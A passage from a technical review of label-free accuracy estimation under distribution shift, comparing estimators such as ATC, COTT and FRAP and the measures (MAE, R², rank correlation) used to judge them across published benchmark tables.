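| τ_w over models | The same orders, mostly near the top | 1 | Which model is best? |
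| Precision among the top 10% | Two shortlists of models | 1 | Which model is best, if a shortlist will do? |

### How the measures conflict

The measures can give very different results. In a small example, three estimators are used to estimate the accuracies of four models, whose true values are 70%, 71%, 72% and 73%.

| Estimator | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | MAE | R² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
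| Always 10 points too high | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Never more than 2 points off | 72 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 71 | 1.4 | 0.95 | −1 |
| Always the same number | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 1.0 | None | None |

The first estimator gives the best model the highest estimate, but a hospital that requires 75% accuracy would wrongly accept all four models if it relied on these estimates. The second correctly places all four below 75% but ranks them in exactly the reverse order. The third has the lowest MAE but provides no information about how the models differ. Its MAE can be this low because the true accuracies are so close together, which is a reason to compare any reported MAE with that of a constant guess.

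A wrong order also matters less when the accuracies are close. Someone who follows the second estimator and picks Model 1 loses only 3 points of accuracy. If the accuracies were 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the same choice would lose 30 points, but ρ would still be −1.

Yu and colleagues found similar conflicts between R² and ρ in real data. Two of their three cases come from OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in 65 classes and four styles, and the third from PACS.

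| Estimator | Target data | R² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo | OfficeHome, real-world photographs | 0.912 | 0.475 |
| Energy (MDE) | PACS, art paintings | 0.881 | −0.911 |
| Dispersion score | OfficeHome, product images | 0.475 | 0.793 |

In the MaNo case, several models have accuracies below 40%, far from the rest. A line from this group to the main cluster explains most of the variation, even though MaNo orders the models within the cluster poorly. In the energy case, the points lie close to a line that slopes the wrong way, but R² does not depend on the slope's direction. In the dispersion case, accuracy mostly rises with the score, but not along a straight line.

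Yu and colleagues conclude that ρ is the better main measure, which seems right for choosing a model. The MaNo case is less clear-cut, because a score that separates the failing models from the others is useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid a failure, and the low ρ barely reflects that usefulness.

The sign of ρ also needs care, and the main papers treat it differently. Xie and colleagues report absolute values, so a perfectly reversed order counts as perfect. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng and colleagues flip the sign only for scores that should fall as accuracy rises, such as the transport cost in COT. Yu and colleagues leave the sign unchanged. Absolute values do no harm if the direction is known in advance and never changes. But in Yu and colleagues' results, ρ for MDE is −0.832 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.535 on CheXpert, and a user without labels couldn't tell which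 direction applied to a new dataset.

### Looking only at the best models

Someone choosing a model cares little how the bad ones are ranked, so Yu and colleagues try two further measures on the models with the top 10% of scores. The first is precision, the share of these models that are also in the top 10% by true accuracy. The second is ρ among these models. For pools of fewer than 100 models, they use the top ten instead of the top 10%.

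They demonstrate both on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a strong classifier of the time got them wrong. Most of the 109 models do badly on it, and MaNo orders these poorly. Yet MaNo's precision among the top 10% is 0.818, or 9 of 11 models, where random picks would average about 1 of 11. Within its top 11, ρ is 0.927. The paper gives the ordinary ρ as 0.209 in its main results and 0.417 in the appendix, without explaining the difference. Either value would make MaNo look like a poor choice here, although it produces a good shortlist.

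The opposite happens with ATC on part of NICO++, a set of photographs sorted by background. Over all models, ρ is 0.952, but among the top ten it is only 0.455. Precision is 0.8, about the same as for MaNo on ImageNet-A, but that score is much easier to achieve here because the pool has only 30 models, so a random choice of ten would have an expected precision of 0.33.

### One model or many

A correlation needs several points, and researchers get them in two ways. In a one-model test, they fix the classifier and vary the target set. In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, for example, Deng and colleagues run each classifier on 95 corrupted versions of its test images and correlate the 95 scores with the 95 accuracies. In a many-model test, researchers fix the target set and vary the classifier. Deng and colleagues collected 180 ImageNet classifiers and 90 vision-language models for their later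 ImageNet tests. They call the one-model design dataset-centric and the many-model design model-centric. The one-model test fits the case of the company looking for its worst site, and the many-model test fits that of the hospital choosing a detector.

Success in one design doesn't imply success in the other. Suppose two detectors have these accuracies and average confidences at three hospitals:

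| Hospital | Detector A: accuracy | Detector A: confidence | Detector B: accuracy | Detector B: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 82% | 75% | 90% |
| Second | 70% | 72% | 65% | 80% |
| Third | 60% | 62% | 55% | 70% |

For each detector, confidence ranks the hospitals correctly, with ρ and R² both equal to 1. But at every hospital, confidence is higher for B, the worse detector, because it overstates A's accuracy by 2 points and B's by 15. A constant bias doesn't affect the correlation within one detector, but here the difference in bias reverses the ranking of the two. Pooling all six points gives a ρ of 0.83, which is high only because accuracy differs more between hospitals than between detectors.

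This is one reason why correlations within a single architecture (network design) are so often above 0.95, as Yu and colleagues note of earlier papers. Another reason is that the test data includes corruptions at five severities, which take a classifier from near its normal accuracy to a very low one. Errors of 3 points barely affect the ranking when accuracies span 50 points, but they can change it substantially in a pool of good models that all lie within 5 points of each other.

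An estimator's ρ can be far lower in a many-model test than in a one-model test. On CIFAR-10-C, Deng and colleagues' one-model tests gave average confidence a ρ between 0.982 and 0.994 for three networks. In their later many-model test, with 65 networks and one set of very noisy CIFAR-10 images, its ρ was 0.049. The same happens with MaNo on ImageNet-C. Xie and colleagues measured a ρ of at least 0.997 within each of three networks, while Yu and colleagues measured 0.453 across 109 models. The two MaNo results aren't fully comparable, because Yu and colleagues used only the harshest severity, which also narrows the range of accuracies. They test mixed pools because someone choosing a model usually has several architectures to choose from. A ρ of 0.99 within one architecture is evidence about which corrupted sets are hardest for that classifier, but it is very little evidence about which classifier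 to use.

High values of ρ also make it hard to tell good estimators apart. For RepVGG-A0, one of the three CIFAR-10 networks, ρ is 0.982 for average confidence and 0.996 for the nuclear norm, while R² is 0.811 and 0.992, respectively. Both scores rank the corrupted sets in nearly the right order, but only the nuclear norm has a close to linear relationship with accuracy, which matters when converting the score into an accuracy.

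Having very few target sets causes a different problem. Xie and colleagues test twelve estimators on three networks with RxRx1, a collection of cell images from different experimental batches. Of the 36 values of ρ, 34 are exactly 1 and the other two are 0.5, so these results can't be used to tell which estimator is best. One would expect this pattern with only three target sets, since even random scores would put three sets in perfect order one time in six.

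### Turning a score into an accuracy

A perfect ranking doesn't tell the hospital whether any detector reaches 80%. For that, a score without units needs a conversion, usually a regression fitted on labeled sets. Suppose a classifier has accuracies of 75%, 60% and 45% on three corrupted sets, with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. The line through these points is

accuracy = 150 × score − 60

and a target set with a score of 0.85 gets an estimate of 67.5%. The slope is steep, so a change of 0.02 in the score moves the estimate by 3 points. The target set may still lie well off the line, even though R² on the three corrupted sets is 1.

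A regression that predicts accuracy can be fitted on corrupted copies of one labeled validation set, but those copies have to resemble the target data. Deng and Zheng fitted such regressions on a large collection of altered datasets. They warn that their models would still return an accuracy, and a clearly wrong one, for a test set with entirely different classes. The same could happen with a set of only ambiguous or adversarial images. They suggest adding such cases to the collection or using a separate detector to reject them.

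A fair test of the conversion therefore uses shifts that were not used in the fit. Xie and colleagues fitted lines on ImageNet-C and applied them to ImageNet-V2 images with ten new kinds of corruption, chosen to look unlike the original ones. For average confidence and the dispersion score, the new sets visibly departed from the fitted line. The nuclear norm deviated somewhat, and MaNo stayed close to its line. This test is better evidence than R² on ImageNet-C alone, although the new shifts are still mostly synthetic.

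The line is also specific to one classifier. In the two-detector example, a confidence of 80% means an accuracy of 78% for A and 65% for B, so no single line is right for both. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) raises this objection to regressions that treat every new architecture alike. Its method learns from many models, using descriptions of the shift between each model's training data and a labeled dataset, and the model's accuracy on that dataset. The method is scored by its MAE on models and shifts it did not learn from.

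Estimators that score each example separately can use a threshold instead of regression, as ATC does. FRAP blends the classifier's probabilities with those of a vision-language model and scores each example by how well the classifier matches the blend. Li and colleagues set a threshold on these scores by ATC's rule. When they instead used the average score as the estimated accuracy, MAE rose from 6.53 to 10.04 points, and the estimates were worse in 15 of the 18 groups. Setting the threshold requires source labels but no labeled shifted sets. The nuclear norm cannot use this method because it gives only one number for a whole test set.

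The MAE of a converted score therefore reflects both the score and the conversion. For example, to include projection norm in their comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the original distance with an adapted version that compares output distributions and yields an approximate accuracy. Its MAE was 5.14 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 22.24 on the satellite images of FMoW. The adapted version did poorly on FMoW, but the original distance might still rank models or sites well on those images.

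## Tests that measure error in percentage points

Most MAE tables come from papers that propose a new estimator, and the new estimator nearly always does best overall, because researchers rarely publish a method that does worse than existing ones in their own tests. Results from later papers by researchers with no stake in the estimator are better evidence.

### Comparisons from 2021 to 2023

Some of these results are out of date, because later estimators have outperformed several of the methods that did best in early tests. Guillory and colleagues compared DoC with other measures of shift in 2021, and Baek and colleagues report that DoC with a fitted regression was judged the best. Later papers mostly test DoC-Feat, which needs no regression, so the poor results for DoC below are for its weaker form.

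In the same year, Chen and colleagues tested self-training ensembles on 59 pairs of source and target data. They compared them mainly with proxy risk, an earlier method that trains a check model to disagree with the classifier as much as possible. The table gives the average error in percentage points for ordinary networks, with the two versions of the ensemble in the last two columns.

| Data | Pairs | Average confidence | Proxy risk | Ensemble, random starts | Ensemble, matched features |
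|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12 | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office-31 (office objects) | 6 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 19 | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| iWildCam | 10 | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 12 | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Matched features gave the lowest error everywhere except on iWildCam, where the mix of animals changes between source and target. Always using that version would have kept the average error to at most 3.5 points. But the test included neither DoC nor ATC, and none of the later comparisons described here includes self-training ensembles. The computation required may be one reason the ensembles were left out, since a full set of 95 corruptions would require 95 rounds of retraining.

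Garg and colleagues introduced ATC in 2022 with a much larger test, covering 20 groups of target sets that include digits, CIFAR, ImageNet, BREEDS, satellite photographs, cell images and two collections of text. They trained DenseNet and ResNet models on most of the image data, fine-tuned a language model for the text, and averaged the results over four seeds. They concluded that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. In their main table, which applies temperature scaling to every method, the better version of ATC has at most half the error of the best earlier method in 11 of the 20 groups. On ImageNet's natural shifts, ATC-NE has an MAE of 0.80 points, against 5.76 for DoC. On the cell images, it has an MAE of 4.47 points, against 4.84 for average confidence.

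Every method did badly when BREEDS introduced new subclasses. ATC-NE missed by 6.6 to 18.3 points on the four tasks, and the earlier methods missed by 20.6 to 31.5. Garg and colleagues also tried DoC with a linear regression fitted on shifted images of the old subclasses. This reduced DoC's error on the new subclasses from 24.3 to 13.7 points on the Living-17 task and from 29.9 to 18.1 on Nonliving-26. ATC-MC, without a regression, had errors of 10.1 and 19.4. The regression brings DoC fairly close to ATC, but it requires labeled shifted data.

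Temperature scaling affected error almost as much as the choice of method did. On corrupted images from 200 ImageNet classes, it cut DoC's error from 25.0 to 12.4 points and ATC-NE's from 5.0 to 2.7. But on corrupted images from all 1,000 classes, it raised ATC-NE's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

Also in 2022, Baek and colleagues compared ALine with four other estimators on ten shifts. They used 50 pretrained networks for ImageNet-V2 and at least 150 networks for most of the other shifts. For ATC, average confidence and DoC, they reported the better of the results with and without temperature scaling.

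| Target data | ALine-D | ATC-NE | Average confidence | DoC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 66.2 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.94 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10-C, saturation | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 4.14 |
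| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 | 0.27 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 0.75 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

ALine-D has the lowest error on seven of the ten, but its lead over ATC is small on most of the CIFAR and satellite data. The lead is largest on the tissue patches of Camelyon17 and on iWildCam, where ALine-D's error is about 5 points and ATC's is about 12. ALine-D does better there even though neither dataset fits its assumption. The agreements are widely scattered around their line, with an R² of 0.23 on Camelyon17 and 0.42 on iWildCam, and a user could have seen this poor fit without labels. The 66.2 for average confidence may be a mistake, since it is so far from the 6.0 that Garg and colleagues found on ImageNet's natural shifts.

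This check does not catch the error on CIFAR-10.2, a second re-collection of CIFAR-10. The agreements fit a line with an R² of 0.996, yet ALine-D is off by 3.9 points. The agreement line has a slope of 0.84 and the accuracy line has a slope of 0.77, but finding this difference requires labels.

Having many networks also helps. When Baek and colleagues used only checkpoints from a single training run, ALine-D's error rose from 1.1 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and from 2.1 to 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. That accuracy is still good enough for many purposes, and a single run takes far less compute than training 150 networks.

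Lu and colleagues published COT and COTT in 2023 with a test on 17 groups of target sets. They trained ResNets for images and a language model for text, with three seeds, and applied temperature scaling throughout. COTT had the lowest error in 11 groups and COT in two more. The largest improvements were roughly threefold. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, COT missed by 2.1 points and ATC-NE by 6.6. On the Entity-30 task of BREEDS with familiar subclasses, COTT missed by 2.5 and the best earlier method, ATC-MC, by 8.2. With new subclasses, COTT's errors were between 5.5 and 10.5 points. (The rows for new subclasses in Entity-13 and Living-17 share seven of their eight figures, so one of them may be a copying error.)

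MAE understates the benefit of COTT over ATC. On some shifted versions of Nonliving-26, ATC estimated an error rate near 10% when the true rate was close to 100%, and COTT avoided misses of this size. For a hospital, one such miss could matter more than a difference of several points in MAE.

COTT did less well on the four WILDS datasets, where a different method was most accurate on each. On CivilComments, a toxic-comment detection task, COTT's estimate was off by 4.7 points and importance re-weighting's by only 0.9. The share of toxic comments changes between source and target, which breaks COTT's assumption. Lu and colleagues also redrew the class mix at random. For CIFAR-10, a class that had made up 10% of the images would typically end up between about 6% and 14%. This small change raised COTT's error on corrupted images from 1.7 to 4.0 points, while COT's rose only from 2.2 to 2.8.

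ATC was the best of the earlier methods in both later papers, though it did not come first in either. This is more convincing evidence for ATC than its first place in 2022.

### How FRAP builds reference labels

Most estimators in these tests rely on the classifier's own outputs, so a classifier that is confidently wrong can mislead them. FRAP, which Li and colleagues proposed in June 2026, brings in a second opinion from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many uses. They used two vision-language models, CLIP and SigLIP. FRAP has three steps:

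1. CLIP computes a similarity between each target image and each class name. FRAP divides the similarities by a temperature and applies softmax to get probabilities. Without the temperature, the probabilities are almost equal for all classes, even when CLIP's top choice is right. FRAP uses the temperature that makes CLIP's probabilities most similar to the classifier's across the unlabeled target images.
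2. For each image, FRAP blends the two sets of probabilities, weighting each by its confidence. If the classifier's highest probability is 0.9 and CLIP's is 0.6, the classifier has a weight of 0.9/1.5, or 60%.
3. FRAP multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the blend's probability for that class and adds up the products. The share of target images whose sum is above a threshold, set on source data as in ATC, is the estimated accuracy.

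Suppose a classifier gives an image a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a cat. If CLIP gives the same probabilities, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If CLIP reverses them, blending the two predictions gives 50% for each class, and the score falls to 0.50. Average confidence would use 0.9 for this image in both cases.

The first step sets CLIP's confidence based on the classifier's, so an overconfident classifier makes CLIP overconfident too. Blending the two can correct the classifier's choice of class, but the blend's overall level of confidence still comes from the classifier.

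### The 2026 comparison

Li and colleagues compared FRAP with nine other estimators on 18 groups of target sets. They trained a DenseNet and a ResNet for each dataset except MNIST (handwritten digits), for which they used one small convolutional network. Their figures are averages over three random seeds and over checkpoints from different epochs (passes through the training data). Garg and colleagues and Lu and colleagues instead evaluated finished networks.

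The suffixes N and S in the original table mean different things for different datasets. For CIFAR and ImageNet, N means natural shifts and S means synthetic ones. For BREEDS, N means novel subclasses and S means the same subclasses as in training, and both include natural and synthetic changes to the images. In the table below, the suffixes are written out. IM is importance re-weighting, AC is average confidence, GDE is plain agreement and PN is projection norm. The lowest error in each row is in bold.

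| Target data | IM | AC | DoC | GDE | ATC-MC | ATC-NE | PN | COT | COTT | FRAP, SigLIP | FRAP, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.86 | 1.97 | **1.96** | 25.05 | 10.27 | 13.80 | 14.77 | 6.04 | 13.81 | 10.56 | 12.42 |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 11.55 | 11.54 | 11.54 | 7.04 | 12.00 | 12.67 | 9.97 | 11.17 | 11.96 | 7.54 | **2.14** |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 14.24 | 14.17 | 14.16 | 8.62 | 14.11 | 14.23 | 5.14 | 8.99 | 9.56 | 7.68 | **3.24** |
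| CIFAR-100, "natural" | 13.06 | 13.02 | 13.15 | 11.72 | 12.65 | 13.24 | 10.73 | 12.37 | 12.72 | 10.22 | **4.00** |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic | 21.30 | 21.26 | 21.39 | 16.94 | 19.48 | 19.62 | 12.33 | 13.73 | 13.66 | 17.87 | **11.42** |
| ImageNet, natural | 7.10 | 5.81 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 2.45 | 1.48 | 8.76 | 3.38 | 1.91 | **1.15** | 2.16 |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 11.09 | 8.14 | 8.96 | 7.73 | 2.57 | 4.07 | 4.98 | 2.67 | **2.14** | 3.74 | 4.76 |
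| 200-class ImageNet, natural | 14.56 | 12.51 | 12.87 | 31.28 | 7.17 | 4.17 | 11.33 | 7.04 | **3.50** | 5.43 | 7.46 |
| 200-class ImageNet, synthetic | 11.53 | 7.99 | 9.06 | 30.22 | 3.36 | 6.86 | 4.96 | **3.02** | 4.38 | 6.14 | 9.98 |
| FMoW | 3.66 | 4.00 | 3.63 | 6.04 | 2.60 | **2.33** | 22.24 | 8.02 | 8.76 | 2.70 | 3.42 |
| Living-17, same | 9.97 | 8.96 | 9.16 | 9.11 | 5.35 | 6.86 | 6.81 | **3.44** | 4.09 | 6.81 | 8.55 |
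| Living-17, novel | 23.55 | 22.11 | 22.43 | 18.38 | 11.11 | 9.26 | 16.91 | 13.94 | 7.75 | 6.74 | **5.37** |
| Nonliving-26, same | 11.63 | 9.54 | 10.01 | 12.63 | 6.87 | 7.98 | 6.54 | **3.18** | 3.72 | 7.60 | 9.30 |
| Nonliving-26, novel | 22.55 | 19.46 | 20.27 | 21.65 | 9.70 | 8.85 | 12.01 | 11.34 | **5.83** | 8.48 | 6.66 |
| Entity-13, same | 12.27 | 10.95 | 11.33 | 11.54 | 5.91 | 6.18 | 6.10 | 4.14 | **3.14** | 5.78 | 8.29 |
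| Entity-13, novel | 20.97 | 19.25 | 19.79 | 17.98 | 10.70 | 8.39 | 12.75 | 10.22 | **5.76** | 8.50 | 5.90 |
| Entity-30, same | 13.61 | 10.93 | 11.67 | 9.92 | 5.62 | 5.28 | 7.50 | 3.85 | **2.30** | 5.81 | 6.94 |
| Entity-30, novel | 23.30 | 19.87 | 20.89 | 15.50 | 10.10 | 7.33 | 14.52 | 11.15 | 5.93 | 9.05 | **5.54** |

Averaged over the 18 rows, FRAP's error is 6.53 points with CLIP and 7.32 with SigLIP. COTT averages 6.72, COT 7.65, the two versions of ATC 8.45 and 8.48, projection norm 10.46, average confidence 12.30, DoC 12.70, importance re-weighting 13.76 and plain agreement 14.87. COTT is 0.19 points behind FRAP with CLIP, and each has the lowest error in six rows. Four of FRAP's six are the CIFAR rows. COTT and COT together have the lowest error in six of the eight BREEDS rows, including all four with familiar subclasses. This agrees with what Lu and colleagues found, and it comes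 from a paper that proposes a different method.

The average also depends on which datasets it includes. Eight of the 18 rows are BREEDS tasks, and only one, FMoW, is field data. On FMoW, both versions of ATC are off by less than 3 points, while COT and COTT are off by more than 8. The mix of land uses probably varies by region, and if so, the transport methods start from the wrong class proportions. COTT's average gives someone working with satellite images little reason to prefer it.

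Projection norm's average error of 10.46 points depends on how Li and colleagues converted its distance into an accuracy, but the distance has also done poorly as a score without conversion. Lu and colleagues correlated it with the true error of three networks on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and got an average R² of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for average confidence and 0.99 for COT. Its best result came from a similar test on CIFAR-10-C, in which Baek and colleagues found a ρ of 0.98, compared with 0.995 for ALine-D.

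### The CIFAR rows

Several estimators appear in more than one of these papers, so the next table compares their errors on the same kinds of data. The 2022 figures are from Garg and colleagues (for DenseNet and ResNet), the 2023 figures are from Lu and colleagues, and the 2026 figures are from Li and colleagues.

| Target data | ATC-NE, 2022 | ATC-NE, 2023 | ATC-NE, 2026 | COTT, 2023 | COTT, 2026 |
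|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 2.85 and 3.38 | 3.15 | 12.67 | 3.33 | 11.96 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 3.87 and 3.63 | 3.37 | 14.23 | 1.70 | 9.56 |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic | 4.94 and 5.76 | 6.63 | 19.62 | 2.59 | 13.66 |
| ImageNet, natural | 0.80 and 0.73 | 2.60 | 1.48 | 2.41 | 1.91 |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 4.89 and 5.06 | 3.41 | 4.07 | 1.42 | 2.14 |

The ImageNet results are similar in all three papers, even though each group trained its own networks. ATC-NE's estimates are off by about 5 points or less, and COTT's by less than 2.5. These results are the best evidence here that estimates without labels can be accurate enough to use, at least for object photographs with an unchanged class mix. But on CIFAR, the errors in the 2026 paper are three to six times as large as in the earlier papers.

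Part of the difference probably comes from the checkpoints. Baek and colleagues found that ATC is least accurate for networks that have low accuracy on the target data, as partly trained networks often do. In the two earlier papers, the CIFAR networks started from random weights and trained for 300 epochs, so early checkpoints would differ a lot from the finished network. The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights and trained for only ten. If Li and colleagues trained in the same way, including checkpoints would affect the CIFAR results much more than the ImageNet results. Li and colleagues also seem to have used CIFAR-10.2 for natural shifts on CIFAR-10, and Baek and colleagues found larger errors on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10.1.

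Neither explanation accounts for the "natural" row of CIFAR-100, because its target data is the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set, which has no shift. Without shift, average confidence should be the same for validation and test images, so DoC's estimate is the validation accuracy, which should be within a point or two of the test accuracy at any stage of training. Garg and colleagues prove a bound on ATC's error on unshifted data, which comes to about 3 points for 10,000 validation images. Yet in this row DoC is off by 13.15 points and ATC by about 13.

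Something other than shift must have separated the validation images from the test images. The networks may also have trained on the validation images. Their accuracy and confidence on those images would then both be close to 100%, which would also explain why DoC and average confidence have nearly identical errors in all four CIFAR rows. Whatever the cause, these rows are weak evidence about shift, and FRAP ranks first only when they are included. Over the other 14 rows, the average error is 5.2 points for COTT and 6.9 for FRAP with CLIP.

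On MNIST, the two papers rank DoC and ATC in opposite orders. In Li and colleagues' 2026 tests, average confidence and DoC missed by about 2 points and ATC by 10 to 14. In Garg and colleagues' 2022 tests, DoC missed by 14.6 points and ATC by 2.4 to 3.5. Both papers used the same three target collections, but Garg and colleagues trained a fully connected network and Li and colleagues a convolutional one. Neither ranking deserves much weight, because each is based on only three collections and one small network.

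The choice of target sets can have a similar effect. On CivilComments, average confidence had an error of 11.0 points in the 2022 test and 1.5 points in the 2023 test, although both used the same type of language model. Garg and colleagues divided the comments by the demographic group they mention in the 2022 test, while Lu and colleagues used the official test data in 2023.

### What the foundation model adds

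Li and colleagues tested simpler versions of FRAP to see which parts matter. The simplest treats the foundation model's predicted classes as the correct labels and estimates accuracy as the share of images on which the classifier agrees with them. Another uses a fixed temperature close to the foundation model's own setting instead of fitting one to the target data. A third replaces the foundation model with random probabilities. The last column leaves out the four doubtful CIFAR rows.

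| Version | All 18 rows | Without CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's labels alone | 10.32 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP's labels alone | 9.21 | 10.2 |
| FRAP with CLIP, fitted temperature | 6.53 | 6.9 |
| FRAP with SigLIP, fitted temperature | 7.32 | 6.3 |
| FRAP with CLIP, fixed temperature | 6.61 | 5.3 |
| FRAP with SigLIP, fixed temperature | 5.65 | 5.2 |
| FRAP with random probabilities | 8.10 | 6.4 |
| COTT, for comparison | 6.72 | 5.2 |

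SigLIP with a fixed temperature has the lowest error, at 5.65 points, compared with 6.53 for the main version. Fitting the temperature to the target data raised SigLIP's error by 1.7 points and lowered CLIP's by less than 0.1. For these two models, fitting helped mainly in the CIFAR rows with CLIP. Li and colleagues defend it as protection against a badly calibrated foundation model, which may be right for some models.

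The random version is a useful check. Its average of 8.10 points is slightly better than ATC's 8.45, as expected, because the classifier's own probabilities still make up much of the blend and the threshold works as in ATC. Without CIFAR, the random version also does better than the main version with CLIP. With a fixed temperature, both foundation models beat the random version by about a point and are level with COTT. But Li and colleagues tried several versions on the same target data, so the best one probably looks somewhat better than it would on new data.

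The errors behind these averages also vary greatly between datasets. On the four BREEDS tasks with novel subclasses, CLIP's labels alone had errors of only 0.9 to 5.2 points, lower than any estimator in the main table. CLIP was probably trained on many pictures of the animals and objects in these subclasses, which were absent from the classifier's training data. On the satellite images of FMoW, CLIP's labels alone had an error of 40.9 points. FRAP reduced this to 3.4 points, but the random version had a lower error of 2.5.

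A hospital could check in advance whether the foundation model is likely to help by running it on the labeled patches from the source hospitals and measuring how often it recognizes a tumor. If the model does little better than guessing on those patches, its predictions for the new hospital's patches are unlikely to be useful.

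## Tests of one model on many shifted test sets

A company that runs one classifier at many sites needs a score that falls wherever the classifier's accuracy falls. Testing whether a score does this takes dozens of labeled test sets with the same classes and different shifts, but few natural ones exist. Deng and Zheng had only five natural test sets for their 2021 study, so they made the rest by altering images. Most one-model tests since then have also made test sets this way.

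### Corrupted copies and a fitted line

The test starts with the regression described earlier, which fits a line to the scores and true accuracies of many altered copies of one labeled test set. R² measures how closely the copies follow this line, so it describes only how the score behaves under artificial changes. Researchers then plot natural test sets and check how far they fall from the line. This second step is closer to what a user needs to know, but it usually includes only a few test sets.

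For their test on photographs, Deng and Zheng used 12 kinds of object from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They made 1,600 altered sets, each with new backgrounds and three of six further changes at random strengths. Later studies mostly use the ready-made corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which don't replace backgrounds.

### Dataset distance and rotation prediction

On the altered sets, accuracy fell as the Fréchet distance from the training data grew, with a ρ of about −0.91 for both digits and photographs. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2021) applied the same design to rotation prediction, using networks that learn rotation prediction and classification together. Across 500 altered sets for each dataset, the correlation between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy was 0.977 for CIFAR-10 and 0.883 for COCO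 (R² of about 0.95 and 0.78).

Both studies then used their fitted models to estimate accuracy on natural test sets. The table shows the estimate minus the true accuracy, in percentage points. The true accuracies differ slightly because each study trained its own classifiers.

| Target data | True accuracy (distance study, rotation study) | Distance, line | Distance, neural network | Rotation, line |
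|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5, 23.1 | +0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| USPS (digits from mail) | 64.1, 65.5 | −13.9 | 0.0 | −12.4 |
| Pascal | 86.1, 86.4 | −2.3 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Caltech | 93.4, 92.6 | −13.6 | −4.0 | −1.9 |
| ImageNet (12 classes) | 88.8, 87.8 | −5.6 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | –, 88.2 | – | – | +3.7 |

The distance line failed on Caltech, where objects stand out against plain backgrounds. These pictures are easy to classify but look very unlike COCO's crowded scenes, so the distance is large and the line predicts a low accuracy. The neural network did better because its input also included the mean and a summary of the covariance of the features. It needed many altered sets to learn from, whereas 50 were enough for the line. Deng and Zheng also edited the three photograph collections with changes that they had left out of the fit. Counting the originals, the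 network was closer than the line on seven of the nine sets. (Their text says all nine, but their plotted errors show two exceptions.)

Rotation did much better than the distance line on Caltech, but it did almost as badly on USPS. Its error on CIFAR-10.1 was also large relative to the true drop in accuracy. The classifier scored 6.6 points lower there than on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, and the rotation line predicted a drop of only 2.9 points.

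Each network also needs its own line for predicting classification accuracy from rotation accuracy. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 recognized more rotations than ResNet-26 (91.3% vs. 87.8%) but classified slightly fewer images correctly (92.5% vs. 92.8%). Jigsaw accuracy correlated with classification accuracy about as strongly as rotation accuracy did (above 0.95). However, learning to solve jigsaws lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 2 points, while learning rotations caused no measurable drop.

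Scores based on the classifier's own predictions have since outperformed both proxies on corruptions. When Xie and colleagues tested MaNo on CIFAR-10-C, they found an average R² of 0.840 for rotation and 0.874 for Fréchet distance, compared with 0.987 for COT, 0.995 for the nuclear norm and 0.996 for MaNo. The newer scores are also easier to use. Xie and colleagues left rotation out of their ImageNet tests because it would have required retraining the networks. Some methods, such as *Learning to Evaluate*, still learn accuracy from labeled shifts.

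### Twelve scores on four groups of corruptions

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (October 2025), Deng and colleagues compared 12 scores. They used three networks on CIFAR-10-C, three on corrupted images from CUB-200 (a dataset of 200 bird species), and five on ImageNet-C. Each of these datasets had 95 corrupted test sets. They also ran the five ImageNet classifiers on the 30 test sets of ImageNet-3D, which cover six kinds of corruption at five severities. ImageNet-3D uses scene depth to make corruptions more realistic, for example by blurring only distant objects.

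One of the scores, class transport distance, is the share of predictions that would have to move to another class to make all the predicted classes equally common. It does not use the model's confidence.

The paper's overall averages are 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.971 for COT, 0.964 for information maximization, 0.891 for ATC and 0.865 for DoC. Some of the paper's averages don't match its results for individual classifiers, so the R² values below are recalculated from those results, with the four groups weighted equally.

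| Score | CIFAR-10-C | CUB-200 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3D | Average | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| COT | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Information maximization | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.875 | 0.959 | 0.944 | 0.964 |
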